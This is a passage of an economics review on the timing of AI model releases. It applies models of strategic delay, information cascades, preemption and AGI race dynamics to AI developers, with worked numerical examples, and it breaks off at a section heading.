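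Whether news ends the waiting depends on its content. A strict rule could reduce the value of releasing and lead developers to wait longer. By Bernanke's bad-news principle, an announcement that rules out the worst outcome should lead more developers to stop waiting than one that improves the best outcome.

In the example of the four developers, suppose they all hold back for six months and then release together. The public frontier stands still for six months and then jumps by six units, to exactly where it would have been without the delay. But the developers are now on the same schedule. If each returns to its four-month cycle, all four are due to release again four months later, and the frontier keeps moving in jumps of four units until ordinary delays spread the launches out again. A single shock could therefore cause repeated bursts that continue after the shock has ended.

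Other shared events can make releases cluster even when no developer has waited. If a chip maker delivers a new generation of processors to every developer in the same quarter, the developers may finish training at about the same time and release at once. An observer who has only the release dates can't distinguish this from the end of a common wait, and would also need to know when each developer finished its model. Government restrictions, such as those that kept OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models from the general public in June 2026, are easier to identify as a common cause because they have public dates.

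### Waiting for someone else to go first

Rivals also learn from a release that another company, with its own evidence, judged the risk worth taking. Each company would like to have that information before it decides, so each has a reason to let another go first.

Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994) works out what happens when everybody reasons this way. The following example illustrates the result with numbers invented to suit AI.

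Ten labs have each tried to build a new kind of AI agent. The technology is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. If it is sound, each lab has a 70% chance of having a working agent, and if it is flawed, a 30% chance. Releasing a working agent earns $40 million if the technology is sound and loses $60 million if it is flawed. Each month of delay reduces these amounts by a tenth. The labs can see one another's releases but not one another's prototypes.

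A lab with a working agent treats its own success as evidence that the technology is sound, and puts the chance of that at 70%. The expected value of a release is 70% of $40 million minus 30% of $60 million, or $10 million. If the lab had no other labs to watch, it would release immediately.

Now suppose the lab expects every other lab with a working agent to release this month. It could wait, count the releases, and release its own agent only if there were at least five. That plan is worth about $21 million after the cost of the delay, compared with $10 million from releasing now, so the lab should wait. But the other labs can make the same calculation. If every lab waits, nobody learns anything, and waiting is worth only $9 million, less than releasing now.

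When the labs all follow the same strategy, the only stable outcome lies between these extremes. Each lab with a working agent has about a 14% chance of releasing it in the first month. At that rate, a month of watching provides just enough information to make waiting worth $10 million, the same as releasing. Small differences that rivals can't see, such as how badly one lab needs revenue, would have the same effect as choosing at random.

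What happens next depends on how many labs moved:

| Releases in the first month | Chance if the technology is sound | Chance if it is flawed | What the remaining labs with working agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 65% | Never release |
| One | 39% | 28% | Each releases in the second month with a probability of about 31% |
| Two or more | 25% | 6% | All release in the second month |

After a month with no releases, each lab becomes slightly more pessimistic, and the expected value of a release falls from $10 million to a loss of about $2 million. No lab then wants to go first, so no new information arrives to change that. If one lab releases instead, the expected value rises to $17 million and the remaining labs become more than twice as likely to release. After two releases it is $29 million, and waiting another month is no longer worthwhile. If the technology is sound, about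 seven labs have working agents, so two early releases trigger about five more the following month.

Chamley and Gale show that this pattern is general. When the number of firms is large, investment is very low for a period and then either surges or collapses. Adding firms does not shorten the period of low investment, because it only increases the number that delay. The delay also cancels everything the firms could have gained by learning from one another. In the example, each lab expects $10 million at the start, the same as if it could not see its rivals.

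The collapse matters as much as the surge. In the example, there is a 36% chance that a sound technology never reaches the public, even though several labs have it working. In Chamley and Gale's model, when there are many firms and they lose almost nothing by waiting, they almost never invest unprofitably but may still miss a profitable investment. Chamley and Gale also found that the risk of collapse disappears when the periods between decisions are long, because a firm that must wait a year to react to the others loses too much by watching and may as well go ahead.

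Two assumptions limit how well the model fits AI. The first is that a firm's profit doesn't depend on how many others invest. In AI, a developer that releases second may lose customers to the one that released first, which gives developers a reason to hurry. The second is that investment is the only source of information. AI developers also publish research and hire one another's staff, so they have some idea of what their rivals have before anything is released. Both differences should shorten the quiet phase.

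Observers could check the theory by looking at how soon other labs follow a first release with their own. A surge within a month is possible only if those labs already had finished models, because a lab that started training after seeing the first release would follow much later.

### Quiet without strategy, and clusters without copying

The labs in the example delay on purpose. *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) describes a quiet period that can arise without deliberate delay. In the model, people keep to their routines, and information that would interest everyone stays private. Eventually one person's information passes a threshold, and that person breaks from routine. Others notice, learn from the change, and react.

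In AI, this could work in either direction. Several developers might each have private evidence that their agents can safely work unsupervised for days, or that they can't, and still keep selling the same products. The first to change what it sells would reveal what it knew, and the others might then launch new products or withdraw old ones.

*Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions* (Gul and Lundholm, 1995) shows that similar decisions can cluster even when people use information efficiently rather than imitate one another blindly. When people choose both what to do and when to do it, those with the most extreme information act first, for a large class of delay costs, so waiting also reveals information. If a lab with very high hopes for a product would have launched by now, its rivals can infer from the lack of a launch that its hopes are more modest. By the time someone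 acts, everyone has learned something about everyone else's evidence, and their decisions end up close together.

Firms can still imitate each other too much. Grenadier (1999), in *Information Revelation through Option Exercise*, studied firms that hold real options and have private information, such as a company deciding whether to drill an exploratory oil well. Other firms learn from seeing the company drill. In some cases this leads to an informational cascade, in which firms ignore their private information and copy the others.

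In a variation on the earlier example, every lab has a finished agent and runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. The gains and losses are the same as before. The labs decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did. The first lab gets a good result and releases. The second also releases, which it would have done only after a good result of its own. The third lab gets a bad result, but it can infer two good results from the earlier releases, and one of these cancels its own. That leaves it 70% confident that the technology is sound, so it releases despite its test. Every later lab is in the same position and also releases.

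If the technology is flawed, the chance that the first two tests are both wrong is 9%, and in that case all ten labs release a flawed product. Outsiders who see ten releases may think that ten companies have independently found the technology safe, when the releases reflect only two tests. This is a reason to be careful about treating wide adoption as evidence of safety, especially after a burst.

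### Waiting for better conditions

Firms may also hold back finished work until the market improves. In *Implementation Cycles*, Shleifer (1986) describes an economy in which firms in different industries make inventions at different times but wait to introduce them until demand is high. Demand is high because so many firms introduce their inventions at the same time.

Suppose a firm has one month to profit from an invention before imitators copy it. The profit is 100 in a normal month and 130 in a boom, and each month of delay reduces the profit's value by a tenth. Waiting one month for a boom is worth 117, and waiting two months is worth 105. Waiting three months is worth only 95, less than the 100 available now. Firms therefore hold back an invention only if they expect a boom within two months.

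If enough firms hold back their inventions and then use them at the same time, they raise incomes across the economy and create the boom they expected. If nobody expects a boom, each firm uses its invention at once and no boom occurs. Each expectation fulfills itself, so in *Implementation Cycles* expectations alone decide which pattern the economy follows. The most profitable pattern is not always the most efficient. A government that smooths out the cycle can sometimes make people better off. But if firms can cover the fixed costs of innovation only during large booms, the same policy can stop technological progress altogether.

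This is probably a poor description of AI developers. A few model launches are unlikely to raise incomes enough, or quickly enough, to increase demand for one another, and rival models compete for the same customers. It may better describe the organisations that use AI, because they are spread across many industries. A bank that automates its lending, for example, doesn't take business from a hospital that automates its records.

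Such cycles may also not survive when technology is changing quickly. *Implementation Cycles in the New Economy* extends Shleifer's model to the United States in the 1990s, when nobody was sure how fast the economy could grow in the long run. Delay is risky then because a firm can't be sure that others share its view of when the boom will come. Firms may introduce their innovations sooner, and the cycle disappears for a time. Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress should have a similar effect.

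Property developers who have direct rivals face a version of this problem. *Real Options and Strategic Competition* (Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre, 2004) summarizes Grenadier's 1996 model, in which two developers each own an old building and can replace it with a better one at a fixed cost. Demand rises and falls at random. When one developer puts up a new building, the rent on the other's old building drops.

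Suppose the first developer builds when demand reaches 100 and the second when it reaches 130. If demand rises slowly from 80, the second project starts long after the first, but if demand rises from 90 to 135 in a few months, they start almost together. Grenadier calls a rapid succession of building starts a development cascade. Both developers respond to the same change in demand, so neither has to learn anything from the other.

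If demand is already 150 when the model begins, both developers may prefer to keep collecting rent on their old buildings. They could wait until demand reaches a level, say 180, at which building together is best for both. But they will also build if demand falls to 130, because building first then becomes better than building second, and each fears that the other will build first. This produces a construction boom in a declining market, which observers often attribute to irrational overbuilding.

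An AI developer's existing models are like the old buildings, since releasing a better model reduces what the existing ones can earn. Two developers whose current models sell well might therefore both hold back a successor and then release at nearly the same time, either because demand has become very strong or because it has weakened. The analogy is limited because few property markets change as fast as AI, and because a two-firm theory leaves out new entrants, who have no old product to protect.

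Announcements can also cluster after bad news. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) study when companies disclose information to investors. They set out to explain why companies in the same industry tend to issue earnings warnings together but don't cluster their good news in the same way.

In their model, investors don't know whether a company has anything to disclose, so they don't assume the worst when it stays silent. Suppose a company knows that it is worth 80, while investors value a silent company in its industry at 90. It stays silent and hopes for good news about the industry. If bad news arrives instead and lowers investors' valuation to 70, the company does better to disclose that it is worth 80. Other companies in a similar position do the same, so mediocre results come out together. Good news about the industry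 has the opposite effect, because it raises the value of staying silent. The result holds only if companies can disclose before the outside news arrives, which gives them an option they can use early or keep.

This theory is about disclosure, so it fits AI test results and safety reports better than product launches. After a serious accident at one developer, others with middling safety results might publish them to show that they are not as bad as people now fear. Safety disclosures would then bunch after bad news, while launches would be more likely to bunch after good news.

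### Buhai's model of AI releases

All these theories come from other industries. Buhai's November 2025 model of patches and pivots deals with AI directly. In it, one firm decides when to upgrade its product and when to publish information about it.

In the model, a single number called the private state sums up the product's technical condition and reputation. The firm knows this number, but the public doesn't. The state moves up and down at random, and the firm does nothing while it stays within a certain band. If the state falls to the lower edge of the band, the lower trigger, the firm pays for a cheap patch that raises it to a target inside the band. If the state rises to the upper trigger, the firm pays for an expensive pivot that moves it to a different target. The firm chooses the triggers and targets to maximize the value of the whole plan.

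An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce bursts. Suppose the band runs from 0 to 10, and the state has no drift but typically moves by about 1 in a month. A patch lifts the state from 0 to 1. The state then has a 90% chance of falling back to 0, which triggers another patch, before it reaches 10, which triggers a pivot. On average, ten patches follow one another before a pivot. The average wait after a patch is nine months, but the median is a little over two months. The firm therefore releases patches in quick runs separated by occasional long gaps, without saving anything up. The runs occur because a patched product is still close to needing another patch.

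The pivot is harder to interpret because it moves the state down, from the upper trigger to a lower target. That makes no sense if a higher state simply means a better product. Buhai describes the upper trigger as the point at which the firm has relied on its current design for as long as it wants to, so at that end the state seems to measure pressure for change. It's also not fully clear from the model why a firm would pay for a pivot, since a patch would be cheaper if it could take the product to the same target. A limit on what patches can achieve would be a realistic explanation, but Buhai doesn't specify one.

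Buhai also argues that when upgrades cost more, the firm waits longer and then makes a bigger change. This agrees with the square-root formula for fixed costs and is a standard result for models of this type. But the paper's worked example doesn't establish it, because the example requires the slope of the firm's value to be zero at four points (both triggers and both targets), and its equation for the slope can equal zero at only one.

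#### The disclosure clock

Buhai's model stands out because it gives the firm control over information. The firm publishes test results, safety reports and release notes at random times, but it chooses how often they come on average. Buhai calls this a publication clock. Each publication gives the public a noisy reading of the private state, which the public uses to update its estimate. The public can't see even an upgrade until a later publication reveals its effects.

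The best policy in the model is to switch the clock off briefly when the state is close to a trigger, so that no new reading can make the public's estimate jump. Buhai shows that the firm then has no reason to hesitate or act at random, and upgrades exactly when the state reaches the trigger.

Customers in the model adopt the product when their estimate of its quality passes a cutoff, where the gain from a further expected improvement no longer exceeds the cost of delay. Suppose customers expect their estimate to rise towards 10, closing the remaining gap at a rate of 50% per year. If the product is worth its price to them at an estimate of 2, and their interest rate is 10%, Buhai's formula gives a cutoff of about 8.7. They keep waiting long after the product is worth its price because they expect their estimate to rise much further soon. The firm also has a reason to stay quiet when customers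 are just below the cutoff, because they are about to buy anyway and a disappointing test result could put them off.

#### Three predictions

Buhai draws three main predictions from the model:

- Shortly before a major release, a firm publishes less technical information, and the results it does publish vary less. Both measures then jump at the release.
- Published performance after releases settles around two levels, one following patches and the other following pivots.
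- A firm's debts don't affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse. If debt affects timing at all, it affects pivots.

The prediction about debt depends on what happens if the firm goes bankrupt. If a new owner could make the same patch at no cost, the patch creates no conflict between shareholders and lenders. A pivot may be expensive for a new owner, and shareholders may put it off or default first. If the firm otherwise follows the best plan until it defaults, the resulting loss is at most the expected cost, in today's money, of the new owner's most difficult upgrade.

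To test these predictions, Buhai proposes counting the documents each firm publishes per month, excluding news stories, leaks and market prices. Steady or rising publication before major releases would be evidence against the model, as would performance results that cluster around one level instead of two. Buhai also expects patches to be more frequent after a major release than before it, which is plausible in the model because a product near the upper trigger is far from needing a patch.

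Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Under Buhai's coding rules, a month with one published result has a spread of zero and a month with none has no spread value, so publishing less automatically reduces the measured variation. A quiet period before a launch could also occur simply because staff are busy or the marketing department is saving its news for launch day. Two levels of performance would appear in almost any industry that ships both small and large updates. The prediction about debt is more distinctive, but many AI developers are private companies that disclose little about what they owe.

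Two features of the model limit how well it applies to developers that hold capabilities back. First, it mainly describes silence about performance and upgrades. The firm makes each upgrade as soon as the state reaches a trigger, so it never holds back a finished AI model to launch at a better time. Second, the model assumes that the firm publicly posts its quiet periods, so outsiders always know when the clock is off and read nothing into the silence. If a developer stops publishing without saying beforehand that it will, outsiders have to guess what the silence means, as in the disclosure model of Acharya and colleagues.

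The model has only one firm, so it can produce runs of patches and large upgrades at a single company but can't explain why several companies would release at once. Buhai does warn that society loses if a whole industry goes quiet at the same time, and proposes that firms stagger their quiet periods. The paper leaves it to later work to study how firms would respond to one another's silences and releases.

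## Theory: how rivals shorten the wait

Unlike the single firm in Buhai's model, a developer with rivals can lose customers to them by waiting, and may lose them for good if people tend to stay with the first product they adopt. This gives the developer a reason to release slightly before its rivals do. Economists call it preemption when a firm acts earlier than it would alone because a rival might act first.

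### The race to be first

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms that can adopt a new technology. The firm that adopts first, the leader, has an advantage until the other one, the follower, joins it. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, use a version in which the cost of adopting falls over time. The two payoffs are:

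L(t) = R₁(e^(−rt) − e^(−rT))/r + R₂e^(−rT)/r − c(t)

F = R₂e^(−rT)/r − c(T)

L(t) is what the leader gets by adopting on date t, and F is what the follower gets by adopting on a later date T. R₁ is a firm's yearly profit when it is alone in the market, and R₂ is each firm's yearly profit when both are in it. r is the interest rate, and c is the cost of adopting on a given date, in today's money. A leader that adopts earlier collects R₁ for longer but pays more for the technology.

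In one of their numerical examples, a firm earns 440 a year alone and 300 a year with a rival. The interest rate is 10%, and the cost of adopting starts at 20,000 and falls by about a fifth each year. The follower does best to adopt in year 13.0, which is worth 577 to it today. A leader that didn't have to worry about its rival would adopt in year 11.4, which would make leading worth 611 today.

But the follower would rather have 611 than 577, and it can get almost 611 by adopting just before year 11.4. The other firm would then want to move earlier still. This undercutting stops at year 10.1, when the technology is so expensive that leading is worth 577, the same as following. One firm adopts then, and the other waits until year 13.0. The leader gives up its entire advantage by moving early, a result economists call rent equalization.

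Rivalry here shortens the leader's wait, but it also widens the gap between the two dates, from 1.6 years to 2.9, because a firm that has lost the race has no reason to hurry.

*Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology* (Tsay, 2012), a comment on Fudenberg and Tirole's original article, showed that their assumptions don't guarantee that this outcome exists. The example also contains no uncertainty, so the leader gives up only the benefit of a falling cost. Mason and Weeds (2003) added uncertainty and found that preemption reduces the option value of waiting and may eliminate it.

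### When rivals hold back together

As an exception, Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may adopt late and at the same time if a firm gains little by going first. This can happen only if one firm's adoption reduces what the other earns from its existing business, as with the old buildings in Grenadier's property example.

Uncertainty can also lead rivals to hold back. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) modeled two firms that can each start a research project aimed at the same patent. A firm can't recover the cost of starting. Each active project has a constant chance of success, and the first success wins the patent. The patent's value rises and falls at random.

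While neither firm is doing research, both can wait for the patent to become more valuable. Once one starts, it may win the patent at any time, so the other has less to gain from waiting and starts sooner. A firm that expects this reaction may decide not to set off a race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one tries to break away near the end.

The next table applies Weeds's formulas to an example. The interest rate is 5%, the patent's value has no trend, and each active project succeeds at a rate of 10% a year. The starting points are patent values, expressed as multiples of the cost of starting a project.

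| Volatility | A firm with no rival starts at | Racing firms start at | Firms that hold back together start at | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 and 3.6 | 4.7 | Race |
| 0.8 | 12.4 | 3.9 and 9.7 | 20.7 | Both hold back |

At a volatility of 0.2, the firms can't both hold back, because either would gain by starting alone before the patent's value reached 4.7. At 0.8, neither would gain by starting alone, and they wait much longer than a firm with no rival. A race is still possible at 0.8 if each firm expects the other to start one, but both would be worse off, and Weeds treats joint delay as the more reasonable expectation.

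Joint delay becomes more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, when research succeeds more slowly, and when the interest rate is higher. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* reaches a similar result for two firms that invest repeatedly in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, they invest on the same date in the only equilibrium.

The value of frontier AI is very uncertain, which favors holding back, but research succeeds quickly, which favors racing. Joint delay also depends on each firm seeing when the other starts, because a lab that can begin a project in secret has less reason to fear its rival's reaction.

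Weeds's theory also predicts a burst of research rather than a burst of releases. In the example, both firms start work when the patent's value reaches 20.7, but each project succeeds at a random time, and the first success takes five years on average. The theory applies to finished AI models only if a release would provoke a costly response from rivals. For example, two labs might each hold back a cheap, highly capable agent because releasing it would start a price war.

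### A catastrophe that both sides share

A large enough danger might seem certain to slow a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if both sides would suffer equally. In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Deployment is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D, whichever of them deployed. The leader pays an unrecoverable cost I. A safe system is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. The expected payoffs are:

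Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both. It therefore cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above a preemption threshold, V_P, that doesn't depend on D. For the leader to expect a gain, V must also be above a survival threshold, V_S, which does depend on D. A planner who counted both countries' losses would set a higher threshold still. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0, the thresholds are:

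| Deployment is better than... | Threshold for V | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following (V_P) | I/[(1 − 2S)π] | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nothing, for the leader (V_S) | [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π] | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Nothing, for both countries together | [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π | 6.25 | 11.25 |

When D is 10 and V is between 1.25 and 3.75, a country would rather lead than follow, even though it expects a loss from leading. Tan calls this range the suicide region. The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because V_S rises while V_P stays the same.

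A country's confidence in its own safety work can lower V_P further. Suppose each country believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. When D is 10, V_P falls from 1.25 to zero. Each country would deploy even a worthless system to keep the other from deploying one it considers more dangerous. D no longer cancels out, and a larger D makes the race worse.

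Tan proposes two remedies. One is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys. If S is zero, a liability of 2D (20 in the example) raises V_P to the planner's threshold. It has to be twice D because the leader's own loss cancels, so the liability must account for the losses of both countries. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, but points out that a smaller liability would still raise the threshold.

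In Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in the proposal it puts up money beforehand and forfeits it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that penalty is certain, it can be much smaller. In the example, a penalty of 4 would have the same effect as a liability of 20 with a one-in-five chance of having to pay it.

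The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets 40% of V, V_P again rises to 6.25, the planner's threshold. If the follower gets 50%, V_P becomes infinite, because the leader pays for deployment and gets no more than the follower. Tan considers some excess sharing a useful margin of safety. Such sharing could also leave each country waiting for the other to deploy a system that would benefit both.

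### If neither side deploys

Tan presents the model as an extension of real options theory, but the thresholds don't depend on volatility. Tan says so, and leaves calculating the option value of waiting to future research. The model therefore can't show that preemption outweighs that value.

A larger problem is that the model compares only leading and following, which assumes that if one country doesn't deploy, the other will. If neither deploys, neither pays I or suffers a catastrophe, and both get zero. The next table adds this case, assuming V = 2, D = 10 and an even chance of either country leading if both try to deploy.

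| A country's choice | Its payoff if the rival deploys | Its payoff if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| Wait | −2.0 | 0 |

A country that expects its rival to deploy should deploy too, as Tan argues, but one that expects its rival to wait should also wait. Racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these numbers, waiting is better unless the rival is more than 82% likely to deploy.

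Adding mutual restraint also reverses the effect of a larger catastrophe, which now makes restraint easier to sustain. If D rises to 20, waiting is better unless the rival is more than 92% likely to deploy. Restraint is harder to sustain when the prize is more valuable. If D is 10 and V is 3.5, just below V_S, a country should deploy if it thinks its rival is even 19% likely to do so.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same assumption. For a nuclear standoff, Tan assumes that a country that doesn't strike first will survive and get a payoff of zero. The threshold for a first strike then rises with D, and its formula is identical to the one for V_S when S is zero. The two cases therefore differ because Tan makes different assumptions about what happens to a country that waits.

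Waiting may also be worth more than zero, because in Tan's model π rises with time spent on safety research. If a joint delay raised π from 0.8 to 0.95, deploying at V = 2 would change from an expected loss of 1.4 to an expected gain of 0.4.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Both can choose restraint from the start, but the model assumes that one of them will develop AGI, so restraint means going more slowly rather than stopping. In the model, countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the added risk as they perceive it. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

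An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first country to develop AGI gets 10 and the other gets 4. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone is sure to win. Both countries lose C if either accelerates. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 7 − C and holding back is worth 4 − C, so C cancels, as D does in Tan's model, and accelerating is better whatever C is. If the rival holds back, accelerating is worth 10 − C and holding back is worth 7, so holding back is better when C is more than 3.

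When C is below 3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither accelerate. When C is above 3, neither country wants to accelerate if it trusts the other not to. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma. They argue that a race to build AI far more capable than people is one, and that cooperation is achievable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

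Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. Once the race is under way, in Tan's view, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, which amounts to assuming that the rival will almost certainly deploy. That may be true of the United States and China, but Tan assumes it in the equations without establishing it.

Tan accepts that monitoring could change what each side expects. If a country can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy, it can ignore V_P and wait until V reaches V_S. But monitoring becomes dangerous when the rival is almost ready, because a country that learns this may rush out an unsafe system first.

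For ordinary AI releases, preemption should be weaker than in Tan's main case, where the follower gets nothing. Several companies already sell competing models, so releasing second still has considerable value. If S is 0.3 in the example, V_P rises from 1.25 to about 3.1.

### A release game for AI models

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies preemption to AI developers. Two identical developers start work at the same time, and each chooses when to release its model. In the worked example, a model's quality after time t is 1 − e^(−γt), so it improves quickly at first and then levels off. The developer that releases first gets a share α of the market, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release at the same time, each gets half. A developer's profit is its model's quality multiplied by its market share, discounted at a rate r.

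With α = 0.7, γ = 1 and r = 0.1, a developer with no rival would release at time 2.40, when its model had reached 91% of its potential quality. With a rival, the leader releases at time 0.38, when its model has reached 32% of that potential. At that point, leading and following are worth the same. If the leader waited any longer, the other developer would do better to release first.

Qi concludes that both developers release at 0.38, and presents clusters of real launches as evidence for this. The model's own payoffs contradict that conclusion. If one developer is about to release at 0.38, the other has these choices:

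| The other developer's choice | Its market share | Its profit |
|---|---|---|
| Release at 0.38 as well | 50% | 0.15 |
| Wait until 2.40 | 30% | 0.21 |

Waiting is worth about 40% more, because the follower gains more from a much better model than it loses in market share. The developers are equally willing to lead or follow at 0.38, but neither wants to release at the same time as the other. One should release at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, the same staggered pattern Fudenberg and Tirole found.

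Other parts of Qi's paper support this reading. One proof shows that the developers can't both settle on the same date before 2.40, since each would gain by releasing slightly earlier. In an extension with unequal developers, the faster one releases first and the slower one waits until the date it would have chosen with no rival.

The model does produce joint releases under other assumptions. If being first brings no advantage (α = 0.5), both developers release at 2.40, but only because they are identical and started together. With even a small advantage (α = 0.55), one releases at about 1.05 and the other still waits until 2.40.

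The developers would also release together if something, such as a safety rule or a shortage of computers, prevented both from releasing until after about time 0.61. From then on, getting half the market immediately is worth more than getting 30% of it at time 2.40. The shared obstacle would cause the joint release, though rivalry would ensure that neither developer waited once the obstacle was gone.

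In the three-developer case, Qi divides the remaining 30% of the market equally between the two that don't come first. The leader then releases even earlier, at about 0.17. The other two have no reason to race each other, because their order doesn't affect their shares, and they release together much later, at 2.40.

Qi also argues that a larger first-mover advantage leads developers to release in fewer, shorter stages, because they lose more by limiting access. If so, strong competition would leave them less time to learn from a small group of users.

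### Three or more rivals

Qi's equal division leaves out competition for second place. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that this competition can make the first releases bunch together. The table uses the cost and interest rate from their earlier example and gives dates in years.

| Each firm's yearly profit with one, two and three firms in the market | First adoption | Second adoption | Third adoption |
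|---|---|---|---|
| 440, 300 (only two firms exist) | 10.1 | 13.0 | None |
| 440, 240, 150 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 15.9 |
| 440, 300, 150 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 |

In the last row, a firm earns twice as much in a market of two as in a market of three. Firms therefore compete hard to be second, which brings the second adoption forward to year 11.0. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to adopt even earlier, at a higher cost. The extra 140 a year it would earn until the second firm arrived wouldn't cover the extra cost. Two firms therefore adopt together, and the third adopts almost five years later.

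The firms in this example learn nothing from one another, unlike the labs in Chamley and Gale's theory. Studies of other industries have found that one firm's adoption often speeds up its rivals' adoption. Researchers have interpreted this as evidence that firms learn or benefit from one another, but Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that preemption alone could explain it. A cluster of AI releases is therefore weak evidence that labs were waiting to see what happened to another lab.

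The race to be first can also disappear if followers do better than leaders. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes earlier work on products that improve the longer a firm waits to launch them. In some cases the follower's better product earns more than the leader's, so the leader has no reason to rush. The two launches still come at different times.

Rivalry thus tends to spread releases out when there are two main contenders, being first is valuable, and the loser can use extra time to improve its product. It tends to bunch them when several firms compete for a few good places and second place is nearly as good as first. It can also bunch them when firms gain little by moving first, when each fears setting off a costly race, or when a shared obstacle has held them all back. In the last two cases, firms wait and then release together, but competition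 for second place can bunch releases earlier than any firm would have chosen alone.

AI developers probably fit the case of several competing firms better than the two-firm case. But they release new AI models every few months, while each firm in the basic preemption models moves only once. A lab that loses one race can skip that generation and try to lead the next. If two labs took turns this way, their releases would come at a fairly steady pace, even if each lab had rushed.

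## Tests of these theories in the laboratory and in other industries

Theories of waiting and racing are hard to test on AI developers because outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model or how much it expected the model to earn. Economists have instead tested these theories on students in laboratories and on companies that drill for oil, mine metals and build apartments.

### Learning when to invest

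In *Learning to wait* (2009), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson tested whether ordinary people can find the threshold in McDonald and Siegel's formula by trial and error. Their 2007 working paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, gives the details. Each of 69 undergraduates played 80 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a cost between 50 and 110 points and showed the value of an investment as a line that started at the cost and moved up or down five times a second. A student who clicked earned the current value minus the cost. But the opportunity could vanish at any moment, and a student who hadn't clicked by then earned nothing.

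Four groups of students faced different conditions. The table shows how far the value should have exceeded the cost when they invested, and how far it actually did. The chance of an upward move also varied slightly, between 51.3% and 52.4%.

| Size of each move | Chance of vanishing at each move | Best markup over cost | Average markup, all rounds | Average markup, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
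| 1.55% | 0.7% | 17.9% | 18.2% | 19.8% |
| 1.55% | 0.3% | 49.0% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| 3% | 0.7% | 49.9% | 33.8% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 80.4% | 60.5% | 79.7% |

Students waited longer where they should have, but three of the four groups invested too early on average. They responded to volatility and to the risk of losing the opportunity only about two-thirds as strongly as they should have. With practice, all four groups ended closer to the best markup than they began. The near-perfect final average in the last row is misleading because the spread between students roughly quadrupled over the session, with some waiting far too long and others investing far too early.

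Students learned mainly from regret. They tended to raise their markup after investing too early and lower it after missing an opportunity. In simulations, Oprea and colleagues found that this habit eventually leads close to the best threshold. But the students had 80 attempts in two hours or less, and they could see what waiting would have earned because the line kept moving after they clicked. An AI developer makes only a few major releases a year and never sees what would have happened if it had waited.

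The third row most resembles frontier AI, because values there swing widely and opportunities vanish quickly. Students in that group accepted about two-thirds of the best markup, even though they had no rivals. If inexperienced managers behave like these students, they will release too early.

The students knew the odds because the experimenters had written them on a whiteboard, whereas a developer running safety tests pays to find out something it doesn't know. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) studied that kind of choice in *Learning to hesitate*. Their participants gathered too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap, and so lost 10% to 25% of what they could have earned. A company that made the same mistakes would skip some cheap tests and let some expensive ones run too long.

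### Adding two rivals

The same three economists then added competition in *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008). In the experiment, 72 students played ten rounds alone, 25 rounds in groups of three, and ten more alone. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80 points. In the groups, the first to invest earned the value minus their cost, and the other two got nothing.

Half the students faced conditions in which a lone investor should wait for a markup of about 50% over cost, and for the other half the best markup was about 80%. When they played alone, the median student invested at a value of about 80 in the first group and 87 in the second. At the average cost of 65, the best thresholds were about 98 and 117, so these students also invested too early. With two rivals, the median fell to 66 or 67 in both groups.

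Competition shortened the wait and, as the theory predicts, removed the effect of the conditions that had made lone investors more patient. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%. Competing students began with a markup of seven or eight points and lowered it as they gained experience, by about 0.1 points a round in one condition and 0.2 in the other.

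This is strong evidence that preemption can destroy the value of waiting, but the design made preemption as powerful as possible by giving the losers nothing. The experiment also couldn't produce a cluster of investments, because only one student could succeed in each round and nobody found out what the others had done until the round was over.

### Do companies wait?

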